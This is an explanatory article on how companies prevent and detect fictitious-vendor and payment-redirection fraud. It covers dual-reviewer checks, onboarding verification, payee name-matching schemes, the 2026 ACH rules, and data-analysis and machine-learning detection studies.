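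Cymek found no sign that either inspector in a pair made less effort than people working alone if the second inspector could not see the first's marks. When second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone in both experiments, so the second inspection was useful even when less thorough.

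A company's second approver can usually see the first approval in the file, which puts them in the same position as the inspectors who saw the marks. The company's second check is probably weaker than theirs, because a mark directs the second inspector to something suspicious, while an approval suggests that there is nothing to find. The experiments also had no first inspector who was trying to mislead the second.

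Cymek also describes an earlier document-checking experiment that is closer to office work. People spent less time checking and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed the document, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. If accounts payable staff behave the same way, a second reviewer could be least careful after a respected colleague has signed, and that colleague is well placed to commit fraud.

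A compulsory second check may not be independent in practice. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of this practice. In one observational study, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, so the signatures on the drug charts would have looked reassuring, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the second nurse already knew what answer to expect, and these "primed" checks brought no significant benefit.

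The review's reasons for poor checking include lack of time, interruptions and a shortage of second nurses. It also cites evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Employees who enter vendors for a manager may hesitate to question the manager for the same reason.

Repetition can also weaken a second person's check. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's hospital units, researchers watched nurses meet a two-signature rule with checks that were "performative at best". One nurse explained that a dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An accounts payable approver could easily think the same about a familiar vendor, but if the vendor was fictitious from the start, earlier payments don't show that it is real.

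People may also reduce their effort because they understand the system well. In *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien had pairs of people screen proposals in a laboratory. Participants worked less hard when they clearly understood how to take advantage of the two-person arrangement, but did not change their behavior when their roles were ambiguous.

These studies support having a second reviewer, but not counting two signatures as two full reviews. A company could hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has made their own, or have the second reviewer gather evidence separately. It could also require fewer second reviews and expect more from each. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving compulsory double checks for higher-risk situations. In accounts payable, new vendors and changes of bank details are obvious candidates for these checks,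 since there are usually far fewer of them than invoices.

### What small organizations do instead

A business with one bookkeeper can't divide the four jobs among four people. When separation is impractical, GAO requires managers to design other controls, and the usual substitute is review by someone outside the accounting office. The Washington auditors suggest using an elected official, a member of the governing body or a hired accountant. Two neighboring governments can also review each other's accounts. In a small company, the owner or a board member could do the review.

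The appendix to *Segregation of Duties* describes how an office with a single clerk might divide the work. The clerk processes invoices and prepares the checks. An outside reviewer examines the supporting documents, approves the invoices, then signs and mails the checks. The reviewer can therefore stop any payment before it goes out, which is a stronger safeguard than reviewing the accounts at the end of the year. The auditors warn small governments not to rely on an audit to discover fraud.

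The reviewer also needs to see the bank's records without going through the clerk, who could remove or alter a page of the statement. The auditors recommend direct online access or an original statement that the bank mails to the reviewer, with copies of the cashed checks. TXCPA's *Making Payments*, guidance for nonprofits from a Texas accountants' association, also advises against letting the person who prepares checks receive and reconcile the bank statement.

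A bank statement is most useful for finding payments that are missing from the books or went to the wrong person. It is less useful for catching a fictitious vendor with a believable name, because the payment looks like an ordinary expense. To catch one, an owner would do better to approve each new vendor before the first payment, or at least to read a regular list of new vendors and ask what each one supplies. In a small business the list should be short, and the owner may know enough about the work to notice a supplier the business has no reason to use.

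However, the owner has to be willing to ask questions. An owner who signs whatever the bookkeeper prepares is no more independent than Wortham's subordinates. Requiring two signatures on a check may not help either, since the Washington auditors caution that some banks don't look for the second one.

An office with two employees can separate these duties. In the auditors' example for a two-person office, one clerk processes invoices and prepares checks, the other maintains the vendor file, and an outside reviewer authorizes the payments. With a third employee, someone in the office can also act as auditing officer, and the outside reviewer can do less.

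Even an office with one clerk can separate duties for a few weeks a year by making the clerk take leave and having someone else do the work. The Washington auditors recommend compulsory annual leave for finance staff, with a clear rule that nobody holds work for them until they return. At a New Zealand school, the employee who ran the daily finances created, approved and paid 77 false invoices worth NZ$375,000 over seven years. While he happened to be on leave, an outside contractor noticed that the invoices for a building project did not match the payments.

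## How is a new vendor checked before the first payment?

It is cheapest to stop a false vendor before the first payment, while the company still has the money. During this stage, called onboarding, accounts payable staff collect the vendor's details, check them against outside evidence, and then add the vendor to the payment list. Few companies run every check in the table, but a thorough process would run them in roughly the order shown.

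| Check | Question | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business reason | Who needs this vendor, and for what? | False vendors that accounts payable staff invent | False vendors from the employee who claims to need them |
| Search of existing records | Does the company already pay this business? | Duplicates and lookalikes of current vendors | False vendors with entirely new details |
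| Tax-number match | Do the name and number belong together? | Invented numbers and typing errors | Stolen identities, and shell companies with their own numbers |
| Company registration | Does the business legally exist, and since when? | Nonexistent, dissolved or very new companies | Shell companies that someone has registered |
| Sanctions screening | Is it illegal to pay this party? | People and companies on official lists | Ordinary thieves |
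| Comparison with employee records | Does the vendor share details with an employee? | Careless insiders | Friends, relatives and separate bank accounts |
| Proof of account ownership | Whose bank account is this? | Accounts in another name | Forged documents, and accounts a thief opened in the right name |
| Callback | Does the real vendor confirm these details? | Outsiders who pose as a known business | Accomplices who answer the phone |
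| Approval | Has someone independent seen the evidence? | Missing or weak evidence | Approvers who are dishonest or don't look |

### The request and the existing records

The request for a new vendor should come from someone outside accounts payable who needs the vendor and can explain what it will supply. A payments clerk who invents a consultant then has to find a colleague willing to say they need the consultant's work. This does little to stop a manager who controls the request, like the one who steered the kitchen manufacturer's marketing to his wife's firm.

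Staff then search the vendor master file for the same business. Tax numbers, addresses, phone numbers and bank accounts are better search terms than names, because a thief can choose how a name is spelled. Two vendors that share a bank account may be an honest firm with two trading names, or one person collecting money under two names. If the search finds a nearly identical name, staff should check whether the request came from the vendor already on file.

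### Tax numbers and company registers

US companies usually ask a new vendor for a Form W-9, on which the vendor states its name and taxpayer identification number (TIN). Businesses that have to report certain payments to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use its free online service, TIN Matching, to check whether the name and number together match IRS records.

An invented taxpayer number will fail the IRS check, and so will a real number with the wrong name. A match shows that the name and number belong together, but not that the person who filled in the form is the person named on it, or that the vendor does any work. Honest vendors can fail too, for example if a sole proprietor gives a trading name and the IRS has only a personal one.

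A company register shows whether the business exists as a legal entity, and often lists its directors and the date it was formed. The Serious Fraud Office advises staff to check the date as well as the registration, because a recent date may indicate inexperience or a shell company. A consultancy that registered three weeks before its first invoice deserves extra questions, although honest new businesses also have recent registration dates.

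Registration alone is weak evidence because it is cheap ($35 in the advertising agency case). The list of directors can be more useful. At the kitchen manufacturer, anyone who knew the name of the marketing manager's wife could have used the list to spot the conflict of interest.

### Sanctions lists and employee records

Governments publish lists of people and companies that others may not pay. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control maintains the main ones. Screening vendors against these lists keeps the company within the law, but it is unlikely to catch a fictitious vendor, because a thief's new shell company probably won't be listed.

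Screening also produces many false alarms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), a law on instant bank transfers, notes that banks' screening flagged a very high number of transfers, the large majority of which involved nobody on the lists. The law therefore requires banks to stop screening each instant transfer for people whose assets the EU has frozen, and to check their own customers at least once a day instead. A company could similarly screen its whole vendor file whenever the lists change.

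Comparing a new vendor's bank account and address with payroll records is a more direct test for insider fraud. There is rarely a good reason to pay a vendor through an employee's salary account, so an exact match is a strong lead. But a thief can easily avoid a match by using someone else's account. The finance manager at the media company used her sister's, which would not have been in her employer's payroll records. A match with an employee's home address might expose a spouse's company, but not if the company uses a post office box.

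### Bank accounts and callbacks

To prove that it owns an account, a vendor typically sends a voided check, a bank letter or a statement. The vendor supplies all of these itself, and forged documents are common in employee fraud. Some companies also send a few cents and ask the vendor to report the exact amount. A correct answer proves that the vendor can see the account, but a fraudster using his own account would also pass this test. The bank that holds the account can provide better evidence through the payee name checks described below.

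A callback checks whether the details really came from the business the company means to pay. The phone number has to come from somewhere other than the request. Staff can take an existing vendor's number from an old invoice, but for a new vendor they need a public register, a website they found without following a link in the email, or a contact whom a colleague has met in person. These sources work well against someone posing as an established business, but much less well against a company that exists only for the fraud, because its owner can set up a website and answer the phone.

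Staff can fail to follow a callback policy without anyone noticing, as happens in Deloitte's *EGF Apparel* (2025), an invented case for teaching auditors. A retailer's assistant controller told staff to call the vendor at a phone number from an invoice the company had already paid, and to attach the evidence to the change form. She reviewed the forms but mainly checked that they included a bank account number. Internal auditors later found the required evidence on only five of 110 forms. One of the other 105 came from an email domain that differed from a shoe supplier's by a hyphen, and the company sent about $3 million to the wrong account.

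The Deloitte case is fictional, but the Western Australian city whose staff rarely confirmed changes with suppliers had much the same problem. The retailer in the case responded by adding fields to the form for the phone number, the person contacted and the date, which make a missing call easier to notice. To be sure the call took place, an approver still has to compare the number with the old invoice or call the vendor again.

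### How payee name checks work

Banks have traditionally sent transfers by account number alone. Before the 2024 regulation, EU law did not require them to verify the payee's name, so a thief could give a supplier's name with his own account number and the payment would go through. A payee name check catches the mismatch by having the bank that holds the account compare the name with the account number.

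The UK's version is called Confirmation of Payee. Six large banking groups adopted it in 2020 under a regulator's order, according to *Confirmation of Payee* (2025) by Pay.UK, which runs the service. The regulator later required about 400 more payment firms to adopt it by October 2024. The service handles more than 2 million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

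The EU's version, Verification of Payee, has been compulsory for banks in the euro area since 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries with other currencies have until 9 July 2027. When a payer enters a name and an account number, the payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank, which compares them with its own records. The payer sees the result before authorizing the transfer. The European Payments Council's *Clarifications about the provision of VOP-services for bulk files* lists the four possible replies.

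- **Match.** The name and account number agree.
- **Close match.** The name differs slightly, and the payer sees the name on the account.
- **No match.** The payer gets a warning that the money might go to someone else, but doesn't see the account holder's name.
- **Verification not possible.** The bank could not complete the check, and the payer gets a similar warning.

The payer can go ahead with the payment after any of these replies. The bank is not liable for a transfer to the wrong account if it performed the check properly, but it must refund the payer if its failure to do so caused the mistaken transfer.

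The result of a name check depends partly on the bank. *A match made in heaven?* (2025), a note from the Euro Banking Association, an industry group, explains that banks have no common standard for matching names. One bank might accept "ABC Ltd" for "ABC Limited" while another rejects it. Trade names, shortened names and accounts that collect money for several companies also cause mismatches. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) treats a difference in legal form, such as GmbH instead of s.r.o., as a close match.

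European companies can avoid some of these problems by checking a tax number or another official identifier instead of a name. The regulation allows this if the payer's bank offers it and the payee's bank holds the same identifier. *Verification of Payee*, an article by Cazenave and Hollette, two specialists at the French bank Natixis, favors VAT numbers because they leave less room for interpretation than names.

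### How often the names don't match

Early figures from France and Luxembourg show that mismatches are common. The French figures come from Cazenave and Hollette and cover December and January. The Luxembourg figures come from *Verification of Payee* (2025), published by ABBL, the country's bankers' association.

| Reply | France | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 66% | 60% |
| Close match | 13% | 19% |
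| No match | 19% | 14% |
| No answer or not possible | 2% | 7% |

Most of the French data come from consumers and from single payments entered on banking websites, so the rates for new vendors could be quite different. Still, the data suggest that a mismatch alone is poor evidence of fraud. Suppose a company checked 1,000 new vendors and got no match for 190 of them, including all five fictitious vendors. The other 185, or 97% of those with no match, would be honest.

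Australia introduced a similar check in July 2025. *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026), published by the service's operator, Australian Payments Plus, reports that customers of one institution abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a no-match reply. Just over 10,000 of those payments, or about 2%, were meant for accounts on a shared list that banks use to combat financial crime. Some of the rest may also have been scams, but many probably failed to match because of typing errors or unfamiliar business names.

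The EBA note cautions that frequent false alarms could lead people to click through the warnings. The first year in Australia was more encouraging, since customers spent about three times as long on a no-match result as on a match. But an accounts payable clerk might not take that extra time after hundreds of harmless mismatches.

Fraudsters have also found ways to explain a mismatch in advance. An anti-fraud coordinator at Natixis, quoted alongside Cazenave and Hollette's article, describes some who claim that the check works better for individuals and ask the payer to name the company's finance chief as the recipient. The account belongs to the person named on the payment, so the check returns a match.

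### Payments in bulk

Companies usually pay vendors in batches, by sending the bank one file with many payments. This makes the check awkward because the sender can't look at each reply on a screen. *Verification of Payee*, a field report by banking.vision, explains that companies often send these files through a system that disconnects as soon as the file is transferred, so the bank can't send back a question.

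EU law therefore lets businesses opt out of the check for batches. Banks have to offer the check, but can choose how to run it. They might check the whole file first and accept the payments in a separate step, or process the payments that match and hold the rest. Most of Natixis's corporate clients were still assessing their options several months after the launch. A company remains liable for the payments it authorizes if it opts out, or if it is told of a mismatch and pays anyway.

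In the UK, the check mainly covers single payments to new or amended payees. Ulster Bank's *Confirmation of Payee*, for example, describes the check for new single payments made through the bank's business platform. But many companies pay suppliers through Bacs, a separate batch system. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on*, by a member of the team behind the service, says Pay.UK was still exploring whether firms that prepare Bacs payments could use the check.

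Most companies would do better to check the account when they create the vendor record, so that a mismatch doesn't hold up a payment run. New Zealand companies using ANZ's *Confirmation of Payee New Zealand* can already run the check when they add or edit a payee. The UK tax authority can check large numbers of accounts outside the payment process, according to FF News' *NatWest and SurePay partner to launch Confirmation of Payee for HMRC*. EU law doesn't require banks to offer such a service, which Frankfurt School's *Instant Payments* (2026) considers a serious gap. The article argues for checking names when a supplier is new or its details change, and against repeating the check for every payment to a long-standing supplier.

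### Do payee name checks reduce fraud?

*Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the banking trade association UK Finance, has the most detailed figures available. It separates scams that redirect a payment meant for a real payee from scams in which the payee is dishonest. A name check should help with invoice and mandate scams, which redirect payments, but do little about purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods or services that never arrive.

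| Scam and type of account | Cases in 2020 | Cases in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate, personal | 2,903 | 1,088 | −63% |
| Invoice and mandate, business | 1,818 | 1,217 | −33% |
| Purchase, personal | 80,214 | 171,631 | +114% |
| Purchase, business | 4,078 | 4,178 | +2% |

We would expect this pattern if the check worked against redirected payments. The smaller fall among businesses also fits with their heavier use of batch payments, although businesses are attractive targets for other reasons, such as their larger invoices. But UK Finance has no comparable figures from before 2020, when the check began, and banks introduced many other fraud controls over the same period. Online shopping also grew, which may explain much of the rise in purchase scams.

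Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) assessed two UK measures other than the name check, including compulsory refunds for victims. It could not isolate their effect statistically, because they applied to all firms at once and many other things affect fraud. An attempt to measure the effect of the name check after its nationwide rollout would face much the same problem.

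Other favorable numbers are evidence that the check prevents mistakes, but not necessarily fraud. Pay.UK reports a 53% fall in the rate at which banks tried to recover payments that customers had sent in error, and the Finextra article gives a 59% fall for payments to an incorrect account. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that 68% of people surveyed in Latvia had noticed the new check, and half of those said it had helped to prevent incorrect transfers. Survey answers can't show how many of those transfers would have gone to thieves.

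Fraud may also shift to payments that a name check doesn't cover. *IBAN-name check*, by PwC's consulting arm Strategy&, describes a Dutch bank where domestic invoice fraud fell significantly after it introduced a name check, but fraudulent transactions moved to cross-border payments. The national figures may therefore overstate the benefit of a domestic check for a company with foreign suppliers.

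### The 2026 rules on US bank transfers

In the United States, Nacha's new rules for the ACH network, which carries ordinary bank transfers, require businesses and banks to monitor for fraud but let them choose the method. A US bank therefore doesn't have to check that the payee's name matches the name on the account.

Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* gives two start dates for the rules. From 20 March 2026, they applied to every bank that sends ACH payments for customers, to businesses and payment processors that sent at least 6 million payments in 2023, and to banks that received at least 10 million that year. The remaining businesses, processors and receiving banks had to comply from 19 June, but because that is a federal holiday, Nacha gave 22 June as the practical deadline. The rules exempt consumers but cover small firms that pay their suppliers by ACH.

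Each of these organizations needs procedures reasonably intended to identify suspicious payments, and has to review those procedures at least once a year. The procedures should cover unauthorized payments and payments authorized under "false pretenses". Organizations don't have to screen every payment or finish their checks before the money goes out. They can concentrate on riskier payments, but they can't decide that no monitoring is necessary. Nacha suggests controls over changes to vendors' payment details as an example of a suitable procedure for a business.

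Nacha's definition of false pretenses covers payments that a person obtains by misrepresenting any of the following:

- their own identity
- their connection with another person, or authority to act for them
- who owns the receiving account

The definition includes an outsider who poses as a vendor, but not scams involving fake, nonexistent or poor-quality goods and services. Suppose an employee's friend registers a consulting company, opens an account in its name, and bills for advice that nobody gave. This classic fictitious vendor scheme appears to fall outside the definition, because the friend has told the truth about the company, its representative and its account, and has lied only about the work. The same scheme would fall within the definition if the friend used a stolen identity.

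A company could therefore meet the new rules with careful controls on impersonation and still pay shell companies that deliver nothing. The receiving bank might notice signs that the company can't see, such as unusually large payments into a new account. According to Nacha (2026), the rules give receiving banks a role in this monitoring for the first time. The rules do not change who bears the loss. Nacha enforces them through its own compliance program, according to *Nacha Risk Management Rules*, a summary by the law firm Venable.

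### Two false vendors that pass

Suppose a warehouse manager has a stranger's real name and Social Security number and wants to add that person as a self-employed maintenance contractor, as the Amazon group might have done. The manager supplies the business reason. The search finds no existing record, and the tax match succeeds because the name and number are real. Depending on local rules, a sole proprietor may not need to register a company. The stranger is not on any sanctions list and has no connection with any employee.

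A matching bank account is harder for the thief to obtain. If the account is in someone else's name, a payee name check should expose the mismatch. But if the thief opened the account with the stolen identity, the names will match. An accomplice answers the callback, and the approver sees a complete file. The most useful remaining check is to ask other warehouse staff, who should know whether a contractor has ever repaired anything there.

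In the second example, a thief registers a company with the same name as an established supplier and opens a bank account for it, as Rimasauskas did. The name check returns a match, or perhaps a close match if the legal form differs. The thief's company is on the register and has its own valid tax number. The business reason is also strong, because the buyer already buys from a supplier with that name.

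Several checks could still expose this vendor. A search of existing records would find the real supplier, with a different tax number, address and bank account. The register would show a recent formation date and possibly the wrong country. A callback to the number already on file would reach the real supplier. A bank check using an official identifier could also work, but only if staff took the identifier from the old record, because the one on the new paperwork would match the thief's company.

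Rimasauskas's victims could not have relied on the EU check even if it had existed at the time, because it covers euro transfers between payment firms in Europe and the victims were American companies.

### Existence, identity and supply

The two examples fail at different points because the checks test different things. Tax matches and company registers mainly show that a person or company exists, but anyone can create a company, and a thief can use someone else's identity.

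Callbacks and proof of account ownership test whether the party asking for money is the one the company intends to pay. A payee name check helps by connecting a name with an account, but First Credit Union's *Confirmation of Payee* tells customers that a match means only that the name and number agree with the bank's records. Comparing the vendor's details with employees' details checks for a hidden relationship, and sanctions screening establishes whether payment is legal.

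These checks don't test whether the vendor has supplied anything, because onboarding normally happens before delivery. The business reason comes closest, but it is only one employee's account of what the vendor will do.

The company can check the vendor again when the first invoice arrives. The Serious Fraud Office recommends that at least two people confirm the goods or services were delivered when the supplier is new or the payment is above a set amount. If the supplier is a consultant, the second person could read the consultant's report or speak to someone who attended the meetings. This check is the most likely to stop a shell company with perfect paperwork, but a pass-through company could still get past it by delivering overpriced goods.

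### Changed bank details and reactivated records

A change of bank details needs the same account check and callback as a new vendor, because earlier payments don't show who owns the new account. UK businesses lost £28.0 million to invoice and mandate scams in 2025 and recovered only £10.6 million, or 38%, according to UK Finance. The average case cost a business about £23,000.

Changes to phone numbers and email addresses need the same care. A thief could ask the company to update a vendor's phone number and, a month later, send new bank details. Staff who called the number on file would then reach the thief. They can avoid this by taking the number from an older paid invoice, as the policy in the Deloitte case required. The company should also log every change to contact and bank details so that a reviewer can see which came first.

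Reactivating a dormant vendor record is similar to adding a new vendor. The business may have closed, changed owners or moved banks since the last payment, and its old phone number may now belong to someone else. An employee could also reactivate a record to avoid the checks on new vendors, then change the bank account. Before reactivating a record, staff should get a current business reason, confirm that the business still exists, repeat the sanctions check, and reverify the bank account and contact details.

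The European Payments Council says companies that opt out of batch checks can still trust account numbers they have used successfully. That is reasonable for a genuine supplier that the company pays every month, but less so for a record that nobody has used in years.

### What onboarding costs

There are few reliable public figures on how long companies take to onboard a vendor or what they spend on it. Some checks are free, including IRS tax matching and the payee name checks that EU banks must offer payers. Most of the expense probably comes from any changes to the company's software and from staff time, especially time spent on honest vendors whose details don't match.

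Suppose a company adds 1,000 vendors a year and spends 15 minutes on a callback to each, which takes 250 hours. If a third of the name checks (close to the French rate of replies other than a full match) also need 20 minutes of follow-up, that adds about 110 hours. At $40 an hour, the two checks would cost roughly $14,400 a year. Preventing one billing scheme with ACFE's median loss of $90,000 would cover that cost for about six years.

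The times and wages in this example are assumptions, and the example leaves out the effects of delay. An urgent repair may have to wait while accounts payable tries to reach a new contractor, and a small supplier may wait longer for its money. In the Deloitte case's fictional timetable, staff took six days to process a completed bank-change form without making the required call. A 15-minute call would add little to the wait in an office like that.

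## How are fake vendors found later, and do the controls reduce losses?

Once a fake vendor has sent several invoices, the company has evidence that did not exist when staff approved the vendor. The accounting system records the amounts, dates and invoice numbers, and colleagues have had time to notice that the vendor never does any work. Finding the fraud early saves a lot of money. In ACFE's 2026 study, a third of frauds ended within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The median was $100,000 for frauds that lasted seven to 12 months, and more than $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years.

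### Tests on vendor and payment data

Software can run simple tests on every vendor and invoice. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82% of organizations said they used at least one kind of data analysis against fraud. The most common kinds were reports of unusual transactions and automated red flags. The table lists some standard tests and why an honest vendor might fail them.

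| Warning sign | Why a fake vendor might show it | Why an honest vendor might |
|---|---|---|
| Details match an employee's | The employee is collecting the money | The employee has a side business that the company knows about |
| Two vendors share a bank account | One thief bills under two names | One firm has two trading names |
| Consecutive invoice numbers | The vendor has no other customers | The vendor is small, or numbers each customer's invoices separately |
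| Round sums | Someone made up the amount | The vendor charges a fixed fee |
| Amounts just under an approval limit | The thief is avoiding a second approver | The usual price happens to fall there |
| Spending rises soon after the record is created | The thief tries small invoices first, then bills more | A new project is getting under way |

Careful companies run the same match with employee records before adding a vendor, but at either stage it can miss fake vendors whose addresses don't belong to employees. IOFM's *Three Vendor Audits Every AP Team Should Be Running* (2026), a podcast for accounts payable staff, describes a diversity program manager who stole about $4.9 million from Facebook, partly through fake vendors. She used the addresses of relatives, friends, former interns, nannies and a hair stylist, few of which would have been in payroll records.

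An adviser quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* suggests looking for post office box addresses and shared bank accounts. A shared account is probably the better lead, since many honest small firms use post office boxes.

Invoice numbers can help expose a fake vendor because a thief may not think about them. Suppose a consultant's invoices for January, February and March are numbered 101, 102 and 103. A consultant with other clients would normally have billed some of them in between, leaving gaps in the numbers.

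An auditor can look for invoices that avoid an approval limit by comparing how many fall just below it with how many fall just above. If the limit is $5,000, a vendor with 15 invoices between $4,500 and $4,999 and none between $5,000 and $5,500 should be checked further. The auditor should also add up invoices that arrive close together, because a thief could split a $12,000 bill into three of $4,000. A finance manager in Canada's public sector told ACCA about an employee who kept transfers just under the daily approval limit to avoid a review. Only a later search of the data across daily limits exposed the pattern.

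The test for rising spending works best on a list of recently added vendors, ranked by how much each has billed. The Amazon group's fake companies claimed an average of up to about $350,000 each within six months. Ranking the warehouse's new vendors this way might have put several of the fake companies near the top, although a genuine maintenance contractor could have billed as much.

Auditors can also check the sequence of events in each purchase. *Challenges of Anomaly Detection in the Object-Centric Setting* (2024) describes an analysis of one company's purchasing records that found purchase orders created after the invoice had arrived. Staff had also changed manager-approved requests to match larger orders, and the company had paid some orders several times. The analysis did not establish fraud, and impatient employees often skip steps. But an insider might also create an order late to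 support a false invoice.

A patient thief can pass all of these tests by using a friend's bank account, irregular amounts and invoice numbers with gaps. A pass-through company may pass them without these precautions, because it delivers real goods, though at an inflated price.

### Benford's law

Benford's law is a statistical pattern in the first digits of many large sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

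P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

For d = 1 this gives log₁₀(2), or 30.1%, and for d = 9 it gives 4.6%. Out of 1,000 invoices, we would expect these counts:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 301 | 176 | 125 | 97 | 79 | 67 | 58 | 51 | 46 |

The pattern appears in an amount that grows by the same percentage every month. The amount has to double to get from $1,000 to $2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from $9,000 to $10,000, so it spends much more time with a first digit of 1 than of 9. Amounts that range widely, from tens of dollars to hundreds of thousands, often follow a similar pattern.

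Suppose an auditor finds that 150 of 1,000 invoice amounts begin with 4, when Benford's law predicts 97. Chance would usually move that count by only about nine in either direction, so the excess has another cause. One vendor might be repeatedly billing $4,900 to stay under a $5,000 limit. The cause could also be innocent, such as a $450 software subscription that the company pays separately for each of 50 offices.

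The test is much less useful for a single vendor. *Conditional probability of actually detecting a financial fraud* cautions that Benford's law describes long-run frequencies, which a finite sample may not reflect. With 20 invoices, we would expect fewer than one to begin with 9, so finding none would not be suspicious. A common rule of thumb for this kind of test is an expected count of at least five for every digit, which takes about 110 invoices. The Amazon group sent more than 1,000 invoices, but only about 30 per fake company.

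Testing the whole company's invoices together provides a large enough sample but hides small frauds. Of 10,000 invoices, about 969 should begin with 4, and chance could easily move that number by 30, so twenty false invoices for $4,900 wouldn't stand out. *Discussion on Benford's Law and its Application* also says that the law won't reveal a single theft or a few altered entries. It adds that the test is inaccurate for accounts whose built-in minimum and maximum are close together, as with a service that always costs between $200 and $300.

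A thief who knows about the test can also prepare for it. *Double-Crossing Benford's Law* (2021) generated artificial data that passed the test, and concluded that auditors should not rely on the test alone. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) describes a trader whose 2,298 distinct customs values fitted the law closely when only first digits were tested, but poorly on more sensitive tests that use more than the first digit. The study leaves it to the authorities to establish whether the trader manipulated the figures.

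### Machine-learning models

Researchers have tried to improve on fixed tests with models that learn what ordinary payments look like. They usually report precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall, the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. A model that flags every payment has perfect recall but very low precision.

The best recent scores on real payments come from *Hybrid Fraud Detection for Government Financial Transactions* (Sukawati and Rojali, 2026), which studied 9,166 payments by an Indonesian government institution between July 2022 and June 2024. One model ranked the payments by how unusual they were, and three experienced auditors reviewed the top 10% (917 payments). A second model learned from the auditors' decisions and achieved 98% precision and 100% recall on 1,834 payments held back for testing.

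These figures are much less impressive than they look. Nobody reviewed the other 8,249 payments, and the researchers counted them all as honest, so any fraud the first model missed could not lower the recall. The auditors judged 894 of the 917 flagged payments to be fraudulent, so calling every flagged payment fraud would have given a precision of 97.5% and a recall of 100%. The second model received the first model's flag as one of its inputs and added almost nothing to it.

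The study also defined fraud broadly enough to include errors in tax calculations, payments recorded in the wrong month and spending charged to the wrong budget code. A fictitious vendor with ordinary-looking invoices and correct tax codes might have passed as honest.

*Applied Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection in Enterprise Purchase Processes* (Herreros-Martínez, Magdalena-Benedicto and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 65,712 purchase records from two companies in the same multinational group. One method was Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The researchers combined this with methods that group similar purchases and look for extreme values. Because specialists had limited time, the researchers flagged only the 1% of records that Isolation Forest ranked as most unusual, up to 500 records.

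Auditors reviewed 200 of the highest-priority records from the combined methods and judged 85% to be worth acting on, for example because they broke company policy. That is a good result for an audit department with more records than it can read, but the 85% is not the methods' precision for detecting fraud. The researchers could not calculate recall because nobody knew how many problems the data contained.

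Other researchers have had similar trouble finding proven cases of fraud to learn from. In *AI-Driven Anomaly Detection for Healthcare Supply Chains* (Bouchard, 2026), a single specialist decided which Quebec hospital purchases counted as anomalies. Mishra's *ERP-RiskBench* used 251,734 real purchasing records but labeled a purchase as risky if its order, receipt and invoice did not agree. Mismatches between these documents were among the best predictors of risk, which is unsurprising because they also determined the labels. A fraudulent purchase with a consistent set of forged documents would have been labeled safe.

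Mishra also shows how a careless test can inflate a model's score. If invoices from the same vendor appear in both the training and test data, the model may recognize the vendor instead of learning to spot fraud. Keeping each vendor's records in only one of the two sets and testing on later periods reduced the scores noticeably.

Because proven cases are scarce, some researchers use artificial data. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) generated 10,000 company payments with fraud patterns based on ACFE's figures. *AuditCopilot* (2025) used artificial accounting entries to compare methods. Traditional rule-based tests found 90% of the planted anomalies but raised 942 false alarms, while Isolation Forest found 98% with 169 false alarms. The best language model also found 98%, with a precision of 90%, compared with 61% for Isolation Forest. The language models tested were small and dated from 2025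 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. These scores measure how well a method finds the anomalies that researchers thought to plant.

Detection methods also differ in what they find. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), one kind of suspicious entry ranked first under one detector and about 3,400th under another. An auditor with time to read only the 100 top-ranked entries would have found it with the first detector but not the second.

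Many vendors have too few payments for a model to assess. Christodoulides (2026), in *The Payment Heterogeneity Index*, analyzed six months of payments by the City of York Council in England, 38,966 payments worth about £169 million. The method flags vendors whose payments fall into unusual clusters or include extreme amounts. It needs at least 50 payments per vendor, so it could score only 119 of the council's 1,896 suppliers. A shell company that billed the council twice a month would not have received a score. The method flagged 12 of the 119 for review, though Christodoulides stresses that fixed fees and billing schedules can produce the same patterns.

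### How frauds come to light

Companies most often discover fraud through tips. In ACFE's study, tips led to the detection of 43% of cases, internal audit 15%, management review 13%, and document examination and account reconciliation 5% each. Internal and external auditors together found 17%, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, so external auditors found only about 2%. Automated transaction monitoring detected about 3%, slightly fewer than were discovered by accident.

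Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. These figures cover every kind of employee fraud, and the mix may be different for fictitious vendors. No real supplier is missing money when the vendor is a shell company, so a tip would probably have to come from an employee who wonders what the vendor does, or from someone who knows the thief.

Employees are more likely to report a suspicion if they have a safe way to do it. Among the organizations in the study, 85% of those with at least 100 employees had a hotline or similar reporting system, compared with 24% of smaller ones. Most tips made through formal channels came by web form or email, and only 23% came by telephone. Employees who suspect their manager need a channel that bypasses the manager. For example, a channel that led back to Kayricka Wortham would have been of little use to the Amazon employees who entered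 fake vendors for her.

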